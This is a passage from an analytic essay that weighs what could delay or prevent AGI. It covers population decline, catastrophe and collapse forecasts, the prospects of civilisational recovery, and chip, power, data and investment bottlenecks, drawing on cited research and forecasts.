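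Their caveat about "shifts in population composition" could become important over centuries. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than 7 children per woman in recent decades. If a group makes up 1% of the population and grows by 2% a year while everyone else declines by 1%, it becomes half of the population in about 150 years. Innovation could plausibly resume this way after a long stall, but only if the group's children kept having large families and enough of them became scientists.

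Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) show in *Long-term population projections* that the later fertility starts to return to replacement level, the smaller the population will be when it stabilizes. If the population first falls by 1% a year for 60 years, it ends up about 45% smaller.

### Innovation may not follow the size of the economy

The best evidence that population size matters comes from very small, isolated populations. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years and that the people of tiny Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses of knowledge had limited importance for the world as a whole.

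Japan's population is falling, but its economy has performed about as well as America's over the past 35 years once Fernández-Villaverde adjusts for demography, according to Pielke in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*. This shows that workers in an ageing country can keep getting more productive, but it doesn't test the Empty Planet result, because Japanese firms can use ideas from around the world. Jones's model is about the total population of all the countries that produce ideas, which has not yet begun a long decline.

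Some of Hanson's readers think institutions matter more than population size. One suggested that innovators with much better support could achieve more even if the population were a tenth of its present size. Hanson had already argued that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In the model of *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), output can outpace a shrinking population if research raises productivity enough.

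Total population has an especially weak effect on progress toward AGI, because companies can keep moving people into AI from other work long after the population starts to fall.

### AI could replace the missing researchers

Jones and Hanson both name AI as the main way their conclusion could fail, and the AI would not have to be AGI. If the population falls by 1% a year, AI only has to raise each researcher's output by 1% a year to keep total research effort constant. In Jones's model that is enough to remove the ceiling, although progress would still slow as ideas got harder to find.

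Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI saved them almost seven hours a week. If those hours come out of a 40-hour week and all go back into research, each scientist does about 21% more research. That would offset 19 years of a 1% annual decline in the number of scientists. Even if the true gain is much smaller, it comes from tools that existed in 2026, before any decline has begun.

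Even if AI stopped improving, it could help for a while, because cheaper chips would let people run more copies of it. The demographic argument is therefore much weaker if AI stalls just short of AGI than if it had stalled in 2015.

### A slow cause against a short distance

The model also gives a simple test of how close AGI has to be. If λ is 1 and research effort falls by 1% a year from today, all future human research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. The table shows how long it would take to reach a goal under these assumptions.

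| Research still needed, in years at today's effort | Years it takes if effort falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 29 |
| 50 | 69 |
| 90 | 230 |
| 100 or more | Never |

The decline delays AGI by about six months if AGI is ten years of work away, and by almost two decades if it is 50 years away. If it is 100 years away, people never reach it. The table exaggerates the danger, because the population is still growing and falling births today can hardly affect the number of researchers before the 2050s. A child born in 2026 is unlikely to finish a doctorate before then.

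Most current forecasts fall in the upper rows. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading laboratory's programmers was mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), although that is a narrower goal than AGI. The LEAP panel of experts and forecasters defines AGI as outperforming the top tenth of human experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Even this cautious panel had a median date of 2050 (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*), which is before the earliest population peak in the projections above.

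A median of 2050 leaves a substantial chance that AGI will arrive later, and population matters most in those cases. But for AGI to take that long, something else would probably have to hold AI back first. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner lists three possible futures. In one, AI progress slows dramatically for reasons that are hard to specify. In the other two, robots do almost all the jobs or superintelligence changes the world beyond recognition, and a forecast of the number of human workers in 2150 would be little help in predicting innovation.

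Suppose a ban stopped AI research from 2030 to 2090. If the population peaked at 9 billion in 2056 and then fell by 1% a year, about 6.4 billion people would be alive when research resumed, roughly as many as in 2004. That would be enough people to finish the research if it needed another ten or twenty years. If the ban lasted until 2300, fewer than 800 million people would be alive to resume it.

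## Whether a collapse could end progress for good

Falling birth rates leave people decades to build AGI first, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen next year. Such a disaster would prevent AGI only if it destroyed, all over the world, the industries that AI research depends on, and the survivors and their descendants never rebuilt them. If they did rebuild, the disaster would only delay AGI, by anything from a few years to many thousands.

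### Societies that stopped inventing

Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China had movable type, the magnetic compass, water-powered textile machinery and ships with watertight bulkheads. The number of registered households nearly tripled in about 120 years. The economic historian Eric Jones saw the beginnings of an industrial revolution there, according to the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who reviews this history in a draft on whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. This progress stalled in the thirteenth century, when the Song dynasty fell.

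China had already lost some skills by then. In 1127, invaders carried off a huge water-driven astronomical clock that the official Su Song had built a few decades earlier. His son and other experts tried and failed to build another from his written description.

Rome also had several of the usual precursors of industrial growth, including rising coal production, extensive trade and property rights, but it never industrialised. Rodriguez points out that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still there to study.

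The British historian Donald Cardwell thought this pattern was general. Human Progress' *Cardwell's Cage and How to Break Free* quotes his observation that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period". The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, named this Cardwell's law and offered an explanation in *Cardwell's Law and the political economy of technological progress* (1994). Every innovation threatens somebody's income or status, and Mokyr says the people who expect to lose try to use the political system to suppress it. If they win often enough, invention stops even though people still have ideas.

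The law is hard to test, because "historically short" could mean fifty years or three hundred. A stall in invention can also go unnoticed while the economy keeps growing. In *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, Mokyr argues that peace, credit, secure property and better markets can make an economy grow for decades or even centuries without any new technology.

### Many rivals or one connected world

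Cardwell's law applies to single societies, and developing AGI requires only one society to be inventive at the right time. In a passage quoted in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law* (2012), Mokyr argues that large closed empires such as China, Russia and the Ottoman state could not stay creative in the long run, while Western Europe escaped stagnation because it was divided. A ruler who suppressed an invention risked seeing a rival adopt it, and inventors could move abroad if their rulers treated them badly.

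Dividing the world into many societies could make it much more likely that at least one is inventive at any given time. Suppose each society is inventive only a tenth of the time. If there are 20 societies and their fortunes are independent, at least one is inventive about 88% of the time. If all 20 rise and fall together, that drops to 10%.

Global integration makes inventions harder to lose, because a method that engineers forget in one country survives in others. But it also makes one country's collapse more likely to harm the rest. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* discusses the possibility that a certain type of complexity makes a society so fragile that the fragility alone causes a catastrophe. As of 2026, the United States and China compete to build AI, which protects against Cardwell's law because opponents in one country can't stop the technology everywhere. But the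 rivalry also makes nuclear war more likely, and AI companies in both countries rely on a chip industry with very few suppliers.

### How Tasmania lost its tools

Political resistance can stop people from inventing new things, but it doesn't explain why they would forget old ones. The best-known case of forgetting is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland at the end of the last ice age. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills over about 8,000 years, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing and fishing spears.

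Henrich's explanation is that the population was too small. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners happen to do better, and a larger population has more of these lucky learners. The average change in skill per generation is

change = S × (ln N + 0.58) − L

where N is the number of learners, L is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and S is how much learners' results vary. Skill declines if N is below e^(L/S − 0.58). For a fairly easy skill with L/S at 8, that minimum is about 1,700 people. For a harder one with L/S at 10, it is about 12,000. An isolated population of 4,000, a common estimate for Tasmania, would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second.

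In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, the philosopher Krist Vaesen objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skills vary and how selectively people learn. If children copied their parents instead of the best person available, population size would not affect average skill. Another critic, the anthropologist Dwight Read, questions whether the Tasmanians' simpler tools were a loss, since they may have been adequate for local conditions. In the model's favor, History News Network describes laboratory experiments by two teams in which larger and better-connected groups were better at preserving and improving complex skills such as tying knots. These experiments support the mechanism but can't show that it operated in Tasmania.

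The model implies that the hardest skills would disappear first in a modern collapse. Even a population of millions might lose the ability to make advanced chips, though almost any group would still be able to make bread.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The most detailed forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The organisers asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events over a year or two, to forecast disasters and try to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results, and Bridget Williams and the institute wrote up the questions on disease. A separate study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters,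 who typically spent nine hours answering its two surveys. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe from any cause kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 (2022) | 20% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons reduce the population by at least 10% by 2100 (2022) | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 (2024) | 5% | 1% |
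| Humans go extinct from any cause by 2100 (2022) | 6% | 1% |
| A pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 (2022) | 1% | 0.012% |

Newer forecasts are in the same range. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts on the LEAP panel put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Forecasts from a group of four leading AI models were 8.5% and 19%. These figures include catastrophes caused by AI, which the experts put at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. AI therefore accounts for about half of the experts' total, although medians don't subtract exactly. A disaster caused by AGI could not prevent AGI from being developed, but some AI-caused disasters could happen before AGI, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help.

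Biological risk may be rising fastest. In the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025. At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic by 2050 is about 30%. However, AI research continued throughout the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed many times more than 100,000 people.

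There are no comparable forecasts for shocks to food or power, which would mostly follow from other disasters. For example, a large nuclear war could put enough soot into the atmosphere to ruin harvests for years, and a pandemic could keep power-station staff at home. Fear of war has grown. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that 36% of the 1,300 people in a United Nations survey expected a large-scale war within a year. The respondents were officials, business people and campaigners with no particular record of forecasting.

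All these probabilities are weak evidence. Only seven disease experts completed the tournament's final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly from groups that already worried about human extinction. The wording of a question can also change the answers. When researchers asked the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. A good record on short-term questions doesn't help much in judging whose long-term estimates to trust. In the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers was unrelated to people's views on long-term risk, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended current trends. Older surveys of nuclear risk also give reason for caution. Experts in 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%,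 and none happened, though that was the likelier outcome even if their estimate was right.

### From a catastrophe to a collapse

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cause more deaths than any other event in recorded history, but more than seven billion people would survive. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, but Europe kept its cities, laws and universities. In a second study, Rodriguez counts civilisation as collapsed only if nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power and government, fail together for more than six months.

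Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, thinks losing half the population could be enough to cause a collapse, because modern supply chains have little slack. Rodriguez disagrees. She finds it hard to imagine essential systems failing everywhere with four billion people left to run them, provided the disaster left buildings, roads and the climate intact. Most of the experts she interviewed thought a worldwide failure exceedingly unlikely in that case. A nuclear war is more dangerous because it would damage all three.

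Human extinction is much less likely still. Suppose a disaster kills 99.9% of humanity and leaves eight million people, in 800 separate groups of 10,000. Even if each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which would be wrong if the same virus or crop failure could hit all of them. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

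### Whether survivors would rebuild

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and permanent dystopia, because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential. But he thinks recovery is likely. Civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times, and survivors would have advantages that the people who built those civilisations lacked, such as domesticated crops and iron to salvage from the ruins.

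Rodriguez estimated how long recovery would take in a very bad case, where people go back to hunting and gathering. Farming arose independently in several places soon after the climate settled about 11,700 years ago, so she expects it to return quickly. Industry is harder to judge because it has arisen only once. Her central assumption is that a farming society takes 10,000 years on average to industrialise. Her pessimistic assumption, which treats Britain's industrialisation as very lucky, is 90,000 years.

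She then estimates how much faster or slower each difference between survivors and early farmers would make the process.

| What differs the second time | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but useful ruins and scrap | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Better health and faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
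| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives about 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 gives 1,000 to 33,000. Rodriguez estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance that humanity would recover before a natural disaster wiped it out, because natural disasters have very rarely threatened humans and their close ancestors with extinction. With a much higher assumed risk of natural extinction, the chance could be as low as 32%. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and has since become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

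The effect for institutions matters most of the five. Without it, the total is only about 0.5 to 9 times, and the central estimate becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. Rodriguez calls this part of her argument very speculative. She reasons that many laws and customs have outlasted the states that created them, and that medieval Europe would have advanced much faster if it had understood the scientific method. Cardwell's law is evidence against her view, because it suggests that institutions favourable to invention are fragile even without a disaster. But survivors would live in many separate groups, and Mokyr argues that such division makes it harder for opponents of technology to win everywhere. Rodriguez likewise doubts that a backlash against technology could last, because every group would have to reject it for centuries.

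Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at Cambridge, is more worried that most people no longer know how to farm. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that past collapses often left ordinary people better off because they could go back to farming. *Metacrisis Salon #9*, a summary of one of his talks, lists the conditions he thinks allowed oppressive states to grow: resources that rulers can seize, weapons they can monopolise and land that people can't easily leave. All three would probably return with farming. If Kemp is right, large states would return too, though they might be as hostile to invention as the empires Mokyr describes.

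The most common reason to doubt recovery is that survivors might not have enough energy. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that a new civilisation would have to develop along a different path because people have already used up the easily reached oil. Rodriguez accepts that this would slow recovery but doesn't think it would prevent it. One American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850, and survivors could mine such deposits without advanced machinery. They could also use charcoal, wind and water. She is less confident that fuel would last through many collapses, as in Vinge's "Wheel of Time" or Bostrom's "recurrent collapse" scenarios.

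Losing knowledge is a smaller worry, at least for basic industry. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and some 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. But a written description isn't always enough, as Su Song's clock shows, and people also need a reason to use what they read. Alexander Rose, director of the Long Now Foundation, points out in the foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them.

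The disagreement is therefore mainly about institutions, and history offers little evidence to settle it. Rodriguez and Dartnell largely agree on the facts about fuel and farming, since he supervised her research. One reader of her draft thought survivors would regain technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years of most collapses, while her own pessimistic estimate is 33,000 years. Neither number supports the claim that recovery would never happen. Preventing recovery forever would take a permanent obstacle, such as a ruined climate.

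### What AI research would lose

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that writers on collapse have no standard definition of recovery. The definition matters for AGI because Rodriguez's estimates only cover recovery to an industrial society, and early industrial technology cannot train a neural network. The first time, people took about 250 years to get from the early Industrial Revolution to the AI of 2026.

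Chips would probably be the hardest part to replace. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips' patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, including mirrors that only one German firm can polish accurately enough. Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads or in confidential files, so a public library wouldn't have it. Henrich's model suggests that such skills require a very large population. Chipmaking also needs many customers, because a new factory can cost more than $20 billion, which its owner can recover only by selling chips to much of the world.

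The time needed to rebuild depends on how far the damage sets technology back. The first three delays below are rough guesses based on how long similar work originally took. For example, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took about four years to build and start production at its first advanced factory in Arizona, and engineers took about two decades to bring extreme ultraviolet lithography from an industry research programme to commercial production.

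| What the disaster destroys | What people have to rebuild | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leading chip factories, for example in a war over Taiwan | Factories, using existing machines and suppliers | 3 to 6 years |
| The factories and the firms that make their machines | The machines too, probably with help from surviving engineers | 10 to 25 years |
| Most industry, while hundreds of millions of people survive | Power, chemicals, precision engineering and a world market | 50 to 200 years |
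| Farming as well as industry | Everything, including 250 years of later progress | Several centuries to over 30,000 years |

Survivors would have some shortcuts. They would know that 2026-level AI is possible and roughly how to build it, because researchers have published most of the basic methods. Better methods can also make up for worse chips. Researchers trained AlexNet in 2012 on two graphics cards made before chipmakers used extreme ultraviolet lithography, and later methods would get far more out of the same hardware.

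Survivors might even have working AI for a while. When Rodriguez wrote her draft, nobody could run a capable chatbot on a laptop, but people can now download one and power the laptop with a solar panel. The chatbot could explain how to make penicillin or repair a generator, and answer follow-up questions that a book can't. Most laptops and drives would fail within a decade or two, so it would help most just after the collapse, when people were deciding which skills to save.

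## Whether chips, power and money could run short before AGI

AI research could also slow without any disaster. Developers have improved their models partly by using several times more compute each year, so they could run short of chips, the electricity to run them, or the money to pay for both. Such a shortage would slow or pause AI research, but other fields could carry on.

### Why AI companies' compute has grown faster than chips have improved

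AI chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. But OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

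OpenAI's compute is growing mainly because the company is spending far more on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A company that triples its budget while chips deliver 30% more compute per dollar can buy 3 × 1.3, or about four times, as much compute.

The industry as a whole has less than tripled its spending, and the largest cloud companies have raised their investment by about 70% a year. OpenAI has therefore been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Its compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's AI compute roughly tripled, which raised its share by about a third.

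OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that share can't rise for ever. If it starts at 20% and keeps growing by a third each year, it reaches 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Soon after that, the two companies' compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling their compute every year, they would then need total AI investment to more than double every year. Even if it only doubled, $1 trillion in 2027 would become $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the present output of the US economy. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

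The world's supply of AI chips is still growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of computing power has grown faster than sales, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

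The world's total stock of compute can grow faster than sales of new compute for a while if the stock starts small. Suppose the world has 1 unit of compute and sales grow 2.5-fold each year, adding 2 units this year, 5 the next and 12.5 the year after. The stock rises to 3, then 8, then 20.5. It triples in the first year but grows only 2.6-fold in the third, and the rate keeps falling towards 2.5. Unless sales speed up again, growth in the stock will slow even if nothing goes wrong.

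### Which inputs could run short first

An advanced AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging.

The dates in the table are rough. The packaging date comes from the research firm Futurum Group, and the 2030 dates for logic and memory come from an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, summarised in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*. The range for text comes from Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*.

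| Input | Recent position | When it could limit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | AI chips took over 90% of capacity in 2025 | Already, and possibly through 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory | AI chips took over 90% of supply in 2025 | Already, and still in 2030 |
| Advanced logic | AI chips took about 12% of production in 2025 | By 2030 |
| Electricity | All AI chips sold by January 2026 needed over 10 GW | Around 2028 if demand keeps doubling, but developers can pay for more |
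| Human-written text | About 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of high quality | Between 2026 and 2032 |
| Taiwanese factories | One company makes about 90% of advanced logic | At any time, if there is a war or blockade |

The first three shares are Epoch AI's estimates for the four largest designers of AI chips. They explain why packaging and memory ran short before logic. Nvidia can get more logic by outbidding companies that make phones and laptops, but AI chips already use almost all of the packaging, so getting more of it requires new production lines.

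Manufacturers have been expanding packaging capacity quickly. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could package roughly 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as many. Output in this industry can therefore double in a year even when there is a bottleneck.

AI companies will find it harder to get more logic chips once they can no longer take production capacity from other buyers. If their use doubled each year while total production stayed the same, their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. The market-research firm TrendForce already describes the most advanced production lines as scarce and says shortages have spread to chipmaking equipment, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. New factories also need ASML's lithography machines, and Patel names ASML's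 and TSMC's capacity among the things AI companies should secure early.

Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a fixed AI model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. A laboratory that gives customers priority has less compute left for research. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers. If its total compute tripled but the research share fell from a half to a third, compute for research would only double.

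Electricity is a weaker limit than it looks, although it attracts the most public attention. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that AI chips need 10 GW, roughly twice New York City's consumption. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that a single leading supercomputer would need 9 GW by 2030, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

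Patel thinks the US can add 20 GW a year. If AI's power demand doubles every year from 10 GW at the end of 2025, it rises by 10 GW in 2026, 20 GW in 2027 and 40 GW in 2028. The US alone could then supply all the growth through 2027 but only half of it in 2028.

AI companies can afford to pay far more for electricity than they do now. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Spread over six years, that is about $8.3 billion a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs about $0.7 billion a year, so doubling the price of power would raise the total cost by only about 8%. A company that has already bought the chips would rather pay for expensive gas turbines than leave the chips idle. The turbines take time to arrive, so a shortage of power is more likely to delay data centres than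 to limit how many are built.

Text is a different kind of limit, because people can't write trillions of good new words on demand. But developers can also train models by having them attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that worked. This method uses compute instead of human writing, though it works best on problems whose answers a computer can check. A shortage of text is therefore likely to slow progress much more on abilities that are hard to check this way.

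In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI found that limits on compute, power and data could probably all be overcome until 2030. The largest danger to the chip supply is that production is concentrated in Taiwan, because no amount of money could replace TSMC's factories quickly. A war there could deprive AI companies of several years of production, though the chips they already had outside Taiwan would keep working.

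### What slower compute growth would do to AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI's ability to complete longer tasks.

1. An AI's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms (A).
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute (E). The model uses Jones's equation for ideas, with experimental compute in place of researchers. Once growth has settled down, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E.
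3. If laboratories divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, *g*. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) × *g*.
4. Suppose that a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Then

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

The multiplier in front of *g* is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

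Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these numbers, doubling a laboratory's compute eventually improves its algorithms 1.9-fold, so effective compute rises about 3.9-fold and the time horizon about 1.85-fold. If the algorithms stayed the same, doubling training compute would lengthen the time horizon only about 1.4-fold.

The assumption most open to doubt is that γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They also tested it on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so if γ is constant, plotting their time horizons against compute on logarithmic scales should produce a straight line.

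The results fell fairly close to straight lines over about a 10,000-fold range of compute. After accounting for differences between the families and tests, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large models on the same text, which gave the larger models less data relative to their size. After correcting for this, the slope explained 95%.

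This support is modest because it comes from only two families, whose time horizons were partly estimated from other benchmarks and partly measured less carefully than METR's usual ones. If γ does fall as compute rises, a slowdown causes longer delays. In a version of the model with falling returns, AI reaches a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability seven years later than on the old trend, compared with two years later in the main version.

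Whitfill and colleagues based their projections on OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumed growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. In this projection, AI can complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

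A slowdown delays harder goals more, because more of the work falls in the slow period. Suppose progress continues at full speed for three years and then at half speed. A goal that would have taken four years at full speed arrives one year late, because the fourth year's work takes two years, and one that would have taken eight years arrives five years late.

The dates depend heavily on OpenAI's plans, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. Other companies could also reach these goals. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

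The main model's most important omission is that AI labour can't speed up research unless compute grows too. The model assumes that only experimental compute improves algorithms, so it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown by only about 60% a year.

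AI could make research labour grow much faster than that. On the appendix's estimates, if AI made a laboratory's research labour grow fourfold a year while its compute stayed constant, algorithms would improve about 2.4-fold a year and time horizons would lengthen by about 50% a year. Progress would continue, but much more slowly than on the old trend, when time horizons more than tripled each year.

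Laboratories are already using far more AI labour. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. The agents need chips too, so they compete with experiments for compute. But as software improves, the same chips can run more agents. The world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. The main open question about the model is whether this labour can replace experiments. If researchers mostly wait for results, faster coding won't help much. But if agents can choose better experiments or catch bugs before a large run, each unit of compute will achieve more, and the delays will be shorter than the model predicts.

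### How long investors can keep paying

Most of the money for AI data centres comes from a few very large companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year, though not all of it in AI.

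Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% to about $62 billion over the year to September. Three of the four spent more than they took in during the third quarter. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably invest $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects slightly more. The extra $270 billion is more than four times their remaining free cash flow, so they will have to earn more or borrow.

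Even $1 trillion of spending would mean slower growth in compute. That is only about 37% more than in 2026, so if chips again get 30% better per dollar, new compute would grow about 1.8-fold, well below the recent 2.5-fold.

Shareholders have become less patient with some of these companies. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its value in one day in October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. The fall was partly due to slower growth in its search business. Microsoft's shares rose, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft had cut its planned investment for the year by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

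AI revenue will eventually have to justify this investment. If data centres and their equipment last six years on average, those built in 2026 cost about $120 billion a year, before electricity, staff or profit. Another $1 trillion of spending in 2027 would add about $167 billion a year, bringing the total to nearly $290 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that all generative AI brings in almost $200 billion a year. The companies also use their data centres for other products, so AI revenue doesn't have to cover the whole cost, but it does have to keep growing quickly.

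AI revenue has grown quickly so far. You and Bye estimate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If the industry's revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so this pace has to end unless AI transforms the economy first.

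OpenAI's growth may already have stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, and its GPT-6.2 model had disappointed customers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). That revenue was 20% below the company's target, and OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). It was also struggling to raise $20 billion from investors.

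In October, Mills corrected some reports that had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, while OpenAI normally counts only its own share. Comparing the two figures would make the recent stagnation look like a collapse.

Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of a problem across the industry, especially when its main rival is doing well. Anthropic's revenue exceeded $11.5 billion in the second quarter (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Landymore reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

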